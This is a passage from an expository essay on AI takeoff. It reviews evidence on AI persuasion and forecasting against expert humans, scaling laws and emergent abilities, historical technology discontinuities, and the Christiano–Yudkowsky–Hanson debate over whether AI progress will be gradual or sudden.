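The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, were paid to do research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This practice may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. None of the 318 estimates for individual human performances was above the AI average. The AI led the coached debaters by about four points, which was almost as large as their lead over the general public.

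Its advantage came from speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made it write replies of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more of these claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

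This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. For the same number of words, the AI was no more persuasive than excellent human persuaders, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if people were near the limit of how persuasive 50 words can be. But they also said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and here speed accounted for the AI's whole lead. The lead might be smaller in speech, because the debaters typed about 34 words a minute and people talk several times faster.

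The essay's actual prediction was about people acting against their own interest. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to testing this in a final experiment, in which participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of evidence because people often give to charity willingly and the sums are small. Their objection is fair, and nobody has shown that AI is better than a skilled con artist at getting people to ruin themselves.

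The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Existing opinions and limited attention may therefore set a low limit on the lasting effect any persuader can have through a single conversation.

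### Forecasting

Irreducible error is easiest to see in a forecast. Researchers often score forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, the best possible average, and one who says 60% will average 0.22. The first forecaster is better, but 0.21 of each average is irreducible error.

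The weak point in this idea is "everything anyone could know." A coin toss is random to someone who is just watching, but much less random to someone with a high-speed camera and a computer. More information or better reasoning can reduce error that seems irreducible, so we cannot tell from human performance alone where the limit is.

AI is quickly catching up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compares AI models with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. On a benchmark called ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. A year earlier, the typical member of the public had still been ahead of every model. AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected the models to match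 superforecasters in late 2026.

They did so slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from three companies were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had gone from forecasting worse than the public to the level of the best humans in about two years, compared with decades in chess and Go.

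Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. The human scores came from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. In earlier experiments, teams had done better than individuals. The company also suspected that AI systems were copying prediction markets, whose prices reflect the combined bets of many people. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

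Newer human results address the first complaint. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters and the best of 173 bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the leading bots' scores as a team against the professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won.

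| Season | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference in the latest season was far too small to be significant, and four of the ten human professionals beat every bot. In another contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives this result as a reason he changed his mind about AI forecasting, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

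So far, the results are consistent with the prediction about forecasting, because AI has matched the best humans without clearly passing them. But a system on its way to much better forecasts would also match them at some point. If people are near the limit, AI scores should flatten at about the human level and stay there. The spring and summer scores look a little like that, but two seasons are too few to tell.

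Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had improved on the prediction market price they were shown. None had, after correcting for the number of tests. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. They may have been about as accurate as the market because little avoidable error is left, or because both relied on the market price.

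Some forecasting questions may leave little room for improvement. In an example from Good Judgment, superforecasters put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100% before the US central bank's September 2025 meeting, while markets put it in the low 90s. The bank cut rates, so if the market's figure was 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064 (a perfect score is 0). Questions about distant or unprecedented events leave more room for improvement but take longer to score. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions, and lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, among the remaining challenges.

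### Weather

Weather forecasts can be far better than those of unaided humans, but there is a limit to how good they can get. Nobody can work out next week's weather by looking at the sky, so meteorologists have relied on computers since the 1950s. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations, beat the leading European model on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. This suggests that human experts with good physical models had not been near the limit.

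Weather forecasting still has a limit. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere double in roughly two days, so halving them extends a forecast by only about two days. Errors in the finest details grow even faster, and meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. A superintelligence with the same weather stations would face the same limit. It could do better by controlling the weather or building far more stations, but those are different tasks from forecasting with the same data.

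### Which tasks matter for an explosion?

Limits on how well some tasks can be done do not prevent an intelligence explosion unless designing AI is one of those tasks. A machine could predict elections no better than a good pundit and still write much better software than any programmer. In Chalmers's terms, the self-amplifying ability would keep rising while some abilities people care about levelled off.

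Speed and tireless searching help with a lot of the work of designing AI, and AI has already done well at programming and mathematics. But the work also involves choosing experiments whose results are hard to predict, and human judgement may be harder to beat at that.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working alone. They doubt that AI is more intelligent than such people in any useful sense. This comparison may be useful for thinking about jobs or about who stays in control, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion. If people can use AI to design better AI, which then helps them more, the feedback that Good described is still there.

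## Do AI models improve smoothly or suddenly as they are scaled up?

AI researchers routinely train larger models to see how their abilities change, an experiment nobody can run on human brains. They have found that a model's average error falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. A single skill, however, may improve smoothly, appear suddenly or not improve at all. Sudden improvements may or may not be predictable, and this matters most for how much warning people get.

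### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its *loss* on that token is −ln p. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, 50% gives 0.69 and certainty gives 0. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates the average loss to the model's size, its training data or the computing power that went into training it. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

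L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the constants from the results of many training runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grow, so increasing only one of them yields smaller and smaller improvements. E remains however large both become, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted.

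Suppose E is 1.5, the other two terms add up to 1.0, and every tenfold increase in computing power reduces their sum by 30%. The loss then falls from 2.50 to 2.20, 1.99, 1.84 and 1.74. Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the one before and lowers the loss by less, but there is no jump. E is only the irreducible error in predicting text, not a limit on intelligence in general.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had found the basic pattern two years earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they reported that some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and that doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Their formulas had no E, though they expected the curves to flatten eventually. Even with the best division of computing power between model size and data, halving the loss would take about a million times as much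 computing power.

Developers used these formulas to make very expensive decisions, but the first ones led to poor recommendations. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that when computing power grows tenfold, the model should be made 5.5 times larger and trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run. To test their formula, they trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens), and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

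Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is no longer a general rule. It is best only for a fixed training budget, and developers train some models on far more data because a small model with extra training costs more to make but less to run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula described Hoffmann's own data well, but that its forecasts got worse as the gap in computing power between the known models and the predicted ones widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats scaling laws as local descriptions of data, not universal theorems. The finding that models improve smoothly with scale has held up much better than any one set of constants in the formula.

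### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Many current models go through a second kind of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which they attempt problems and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Here researchers usually track the share of problems solved instead of the loss. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that this share follows an S-shaped curve:

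R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the computing power, C_mid is the amount that brings half of the total gain, and B controls the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 80%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 hours of chip time. It solves about 25% of the problems after 1,000 hours, 50% after 10,000, 75% after 100,000 and 79% after a million. The rise in the middle is part of a smooth curve, though it could be mistaken for a breakthrough. The ceiling applies only to one model, one training method and one set of problems, so it would be a mistake to read the flattening at the end as a limit on AI in general.

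Forecasts for reinforcement learning cover a much shorter range than forecasts for loss. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in mathematics they were highly reliable up to twice the computing power of the known results, but that they were more variable in coding and planning. It also notes that the ceiling usually shows up only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law exists for arbitrary reinforcement learning tasks. One difficulty is that the model learns from its own attempts, so its training data changes as it improves.

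Models can also use more computing power while answering, by writing out their reasoning or trying repeatedly. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose fairly steadily each time this computing power was multiplied. But repeated attempts can turn a very low success rate into a much higher one. If attempts are independent and a computer can check the answers, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A model that solves it in 0.01% of attempts has only a 1% chance. An ordinary test with one attempt per problem would hardly distinguish the two models.

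### Emergent abilities

The debate about sudden improvement began in earnest with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Typically, scores stay near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rise well above it. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with training compute measured in arithmetic operations.

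| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding eight-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from written reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
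| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3's developers had suspected that its design prevented it from learning the task in the last row. Wei and colleagues point out that a larger model of broadly the same design later did it. A long plateau is therefore not necessarily a permanent limit.

The sizes in the table are not fixed requirements. A later model, LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, after training on more data. Some of the suddenness also comes from large gaps in size between models. PaLM came in versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, so any improvement between those sizes looks like a single step.

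### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many emergent abilities come from the way researchers score tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model earns a point only if it gets all of them right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The model's chance of earning the point is then its accuracy on one step raised to the power 20. For the same reason, an 18-step stone tool was much harder to pass on than a six-step one.

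| Accuracy on each step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |

A small improvement on each step, from 95% to 99%, raises success on the 20-step task by 46 percentage points. On the 100-step task, improving from 80% to 95% on each step would barely change the success rate, which would stay below 1%.

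Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. The ability appeared suddenly when they counted only completely correct answers, but improved smoothly when they counted how many digits or other tokens were wrong in the same answers. They also made the tests longer, because a model that is right once in 1,000 questions will usually score zero on a test of 100. On the longer tests, even the smallest model scored above chance.

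Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect, even without multiple steps. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 49% and the wrong one 51% gets no marks, but a tiny change in those probabilities would give it full marks. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of claimed emergent abilities involved either multiple-choice marking or marking that required an exact match with the correct text. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by counting only results whose error fell below a cutoff.

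They did not claim that emergent abilities never exist, and their own method has critics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from phonetic symbols, on which performance still jumps under other measures. It also criticizes the score they used to search for sudden improvements, which divides the total gain by the median gain from one model size to the next. According to the survey, this ratio has to be about 100 for an improvement to count as sudden. Models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step sudden.

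### Late starts and lucky runs

Some skills appear only once a model's loss is low enough, even when scoring isn't all-or-nothing. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight tests, but on the other four, which contained exam questions and maths word problems, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the researchers also measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer, and found the same threshold.

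Once loss fell below the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so this was a bend in the curve rather than a jump. Simple extrapolation still couldn't have predicted the rise, because models with losses above 2.2 showed no trend to extend. The 2.2 figure depends on the training text and how it was split into tokens, so it can't be applied to other models.

Luck can also make gradual progress look sudden. Training starts from random parameter values and uses examples in random order, and developers usually train only one large model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained about 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

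Suppose a model's chance of success is 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% at four increasing sizes. If one model is trained at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes. That looks like a jump between the second and third sizes, although the chance of success rose steadily.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method did not cause the split here. They also found a minimum size below which no run succeeded, but it was much smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded. To study larger language models without paying for full training, they randomised part of an existing one in 80 different ways and trained the copies further, partly on MMLU questions. With the right mix of data, some copies scored at least as well as guessing and others scored almost zero. The second group had not learned to give answers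 in the required format, so their scores did not measure their knowledge of subjects such as history or law.

### Sudden changes during training

Tests of finished models don't show how a skill arose, so researchers also examine models while they are learning. The best-studied sudden change in language models is the formation of *induction heads*. An attention head is a part of a model that brings in information from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in the text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head finds what followed "Mrs" last time and makes "Dursley" more likely. It relies on a second head, in an earlier layer, that links each token to the one before it, and neither head is much use for this purpose without the other.

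*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in every model studied with more than one layer. In the same period, models became much better at using earlier text. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. The change left a visible bump in the average loss. One-layer models also improved when the researchers altered their design so that they could form induction heads. Removing the heads from small models took away much of their ability to use earlier text, but for large models the evidence linking the heads to this ability is only correlational.

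In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar jumps in ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different points in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of a model just after a jump on an earlier version of the same model, the earlier version gained most of the missing skill. This is good evidence that the jump happens inside the model and isn't just an artifact of the test. But the largest of these models had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

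Grokking is a long delay between memorising examples and generalising from them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of all the division problems in a number system that wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12. The network answered these almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but took nearly a million to do as well on the other half, with little sign of progress for the first 100,000. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) caused grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Grokking therefore depends on how a network is trained and can be avoided.

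Grokking requires a network to see the same examples many times. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks suddenly mastered tasks even when they saw each example only once and so could not memorise it. Before the jump, useful internal features had built up gradually without affecting the results. So the score can jump even though the underlying learning is gradual, and a researcher who examined the network's internal features might be able to predict the jump.

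### Smooth averages made of small jumps

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even while the model goes through thousands of sudden changes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, or *quanta*, each of which it has either learned or not, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th piece is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the average loss of a model that has learned the first n pieces exceeds the floor by roughly a constant times 1/n^α. This is a power law, like the terms in Hoffmann's formula.

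With α = 1, for example, a model that has learned 100 pieces has removed 99.4% of the avoidable loss, and the hundredth piece accounts for only about one part in 16,000 of that loss. If that piece were the ability to multiply, it might arrive all at once without visibly changing the average. Olsson and colleagues similarly say that the arrival of arithmetic would be "microscopic" on the loss curve. Induction heads are unusual in that their arrival is visible on the curve, because they help with so many tokens.

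Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, while their average loss followed a smooth power law. This proves that sudden improvements can produce a smooth average, but not that they do in language models. In language models, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, and only some tokens showed a single sharp drop. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most predictions depend on several pieces of knowledge, but gradual learning would produce the same pattern.

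Later work supports the theory only in part. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar division into subtasks from the structure of data, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel.

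### Predicting a sudden skill

A sudden change can still be predictable. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a simplified model, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of text the model reads at once. In the 20-step example, one could forecast success on the whole task from accuracy on single steps. A skill that improves smoothly can also be hard to predict if its rate of improvement changes for unknown reasons.

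Real tests are less orderly than either example. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that task scores can follow simple power laws in controlled experiments, but are generally much harder to forecast reliably than loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and worsens on the rest. They trained a neural network on the records of earlier models to predict later scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula.

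A forecaster could achieve that impressive average and still miss a sudden jump in performance on one task. Forecasts also cover only skills that somebody has thought to test. Zhao and colleagues mention a way to get earlier warning, based on work by Snell and others. Researchers give smaller models extra training on the task itself, and some of these models then show a skill that would otherwise appear only in larger ones. But researchers still have to know which skill to look for.

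### From smooth error to sudden usefulness

Schaeffer's critique explains why some jumps appear in test results, but those jumps can still matter, because people often want a whole task done. A computer program with one bad line in 20 may not run. If an AI succeeds at a 20-step experiment 36% of the time, a researcher has to check everything it does. At 82%, the researcher might leave it to run overnight and rerun the failed attempts in the morning.

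If a model makes a mistake on 5% of steps but learns to catch and repair four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of steps end up wrong. Its chance of getting every step of a 20-step task right rises from 36% to 82%, even though its first attempts are no better. Learning to check its work could therefore bring a sudden gain on long tasks even if every other skill grew slowly.

An AI's usefulness also depends on the alternatives. A company has little reason to pay £11 for an AI to do work that a person does equally well for £10, but it may switch all of that work to the AI when the price falls to £9. Across an economy, these switches would happen at different times for different jobs and could add up to a fairly smooth trend, as Michaud's small jumps do. AI research has fewer kinds of task to average over, so AI's contribution to its own improvement could rise more abruptly than its contribution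 to the economy.

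## How often does a technology jump ahead of its trend?

Researchers have been scaling up language models for only a few years, but records of some other technologies go back centuries. If most of those technologies improved steadily, that is a reason to expect the same of AI.

AI Impacts collected such records to see how often progress jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, covers 38 trends (37 by another of its counts), from the height of buildings to the price of books. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the main result, which is that ten events each clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

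### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of sudden progress by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers then looked for related measures that people might care about and that had usable historical data. They dropped many suggestions because they could not find such a measure.

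For each new record, they calculated how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, and subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure rises by 2 units a year and stands at 100. A year later, an invention takes it to 350. That gain of 250 units would have taken 125 years at the earlier rate but took only one, so the jump is 124 years.

The size of a jump, measured in years, depends heavily on the earlier trend. If the measure had been growing by 2% a year, it would have taken about 63 years to get from 100 to 350, and the jump would be only 62 years. If it had been rising by 0.2 units a year, the jump would be 1,249 years. So a jump of a thousand years may mean that the invention was extraordinary, or that the measure had barely been rising before it.

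AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. A researcher also judged whether each jump was *robust*, meaning that earlier progress had been regular enough for the new value to be clearly off the trend. Altogether, 63 events produced jumps of ten years or more, in 20 of the 38 trends. These ten produced jumps that were both large and robust:

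| Event | Measure | Jump (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
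| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The material YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by ship, which took over a week. The first telegraph cable, which worked for only about a month, took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was far faster than a ship for a 140-character message, the length AI Impacts chose, but slower for messages over about 1,400 words. The total capacity of the cables under the Atlantic, which AI Impacts tracked from 1956, grew smoothly.

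Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. They used a source of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, and the project to build them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, though AI Impacts' cost estimates are very uncertain.

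### What the large jumps had in common

Four of the ten events set records for speed across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the speed of the fastest liners a few years later. Planes improved over the next sixteen years, but none could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross, so they didn't affect the Atlantic record. The first plane to make the crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so those years of gradual improvement appeared in the record as a single jump.

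Someone who plotted the range and speed of planes separately could have predicted this. Missiles were even more predictable, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest. Grace argues that anyone watching rockets improve faster than planes could have forecast a large jump in the speed record.

Other jumps came from projects of doubtful value. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles high but was only accurate enough to hit a city, and Germany used it to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

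Across the whole collection, too, jumps were more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, two of them large, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six of those 22 tracked something closer to what a product is for, such as how well a drug treats syphilis, and AI Impacts counted no large jumps in them.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The pyramids were not followed by faster progress, since nobody built anything taller than the tallest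 of them for nearly four thousand years.

### Selection, thin records and the choice of measure

AI Impacts looked for jumps, so its cases are far from a random sample. The group describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. It may also have missed some jumps, because it did not follow every trend through its whole history.

Old records are often incomplete. Two machines for removing seeds from cotton, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of over a thousand years each, but AI Impacts says this could easily be due to ignorance of earlier machines. The amount of cotton a worker can clean per day is one of the six measures of what a product is for, so if those two jumps were real, the most reassuring result in the collection would be wrong.

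The size of a jump also depends on the measure chosen. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time. Even when the measure is fixed, the size of the jump can depend on the curve used for the trend. The sizes of Royal Navy ships fit an accelerating curve quite well, and if ships in general followed it, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend instead of 400.

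Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies, which he considered roughly random. He estimated that four to twelve of them (8% to 24%) had big jumps. Researchers who study the same history disagree about which inventions count. Sempere's twelve include printing, but AI Impacts found jumps in the number of books and none that clearly broke the trend.

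### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds gives a general reason to expect gradual progress. If something is valuable, many people will be trying to make it. A slightly worse version is easier to make and usually almost as useful, so somebody will probably make that first. By the same reasoning, he argues, if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over.

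Christiano proposed counting progress as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even "slow" progress is therefore fast compared with an economy that doubles every 20 years, which grows by 3.5% a year. Christiano expects AI to change the world sooner if progress is slow, because weaker systems will already be having large effects.

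AI Impacts' results partly support this argument, since jumps were much more common in features that few people were trying to maximise. But many people badly wanted faster messages across the Atlantic, and the telegraph was still a huge jump. Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument.

### Thresholds and missing ingredients

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in 2021. He accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always comes first, but denies that it has to be nearly as useful or come much earlier. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which could almost sustain a chain reaction about an hour before it did.

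Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the number is 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 they multiply to about 22 billion, even though the two reactors could be almost identical in design.

An invention can also be useless without one essential ingredient. A telegraph cable that stops 90% of the way across the ocean can't carry messages to the other side. Yudkowsky knew of no cryptocurrency that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year before it and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also returned to his argument from human evolution.

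This reply is strongest where the missing part makes everything else useless. People can often make up for a skill an AI lacks, for example by checking its output or doing one step of a task themselves, so an AI with 19 of the 20 skills needed for a job could still save a lot of work. This would not work in jobs where people are too slow to take part.

Yudkowsky also objects to using economic output as the test, because regulations and slow adoption might hold back AI's economic effects until it was powerful enough to bypass them. Suppose companies need five years to adopt a new system, but researchers need only two to get from a useful AI to a superhuman one. World output would then not have time to double gradually, even if every new model was only slightly better than the last.

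A steady trend also doesn't show when something important will happen. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, accepts that straight lines on graphs often continue for another year or two. But it is hard to know which height on the line corresponds to which change in the real world.

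Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they disagreed and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI reached that level in 2025. Christiano had said in advance that this might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he had also said it would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people work, because few people had invested in automatic theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extend.

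### Changes in how fast the economy grows

Robin Hanson defends a different kind of gradualism. According to Astral Codex Ten, he argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 that an AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Yet in a 2000 paper, Hanson modelled the eras of hunting, farming and industry as periods of exponential growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

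A new period of faster growth can start without a jump in output. If an economy that doubled every 20 years began to double every ten weeks, it would be only about 1% larger the next day, but about 37 times larger a year later. According to *A note on historical economic growth*, Hanson thought a change on this scale could come within a century if past shifts are a guide.

In Hanson's model, the shift to farming was sharp because farming largely replaced hunting, and the shift to industry was smoother because industry and farming supported each other. Christiano's test gives the same result. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the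 beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow on this test. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, successive doublings from the Middle Ages onwards took about 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, so none was more than three times as fast as the last.

These figures also fit an account in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger, an idea David Roodman explored for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Choosing between the two accounts is hard because estimates of output thousands of years ago are little better than guesses. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the developer of one statistical model conceded that the data may be too poor for sophisticated mathematics to add much to verbal argument. Neither account explains why growth has slowed since about 1975. Hanson also predicts the next shift from only two earlier ones.

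### A base rate for AI

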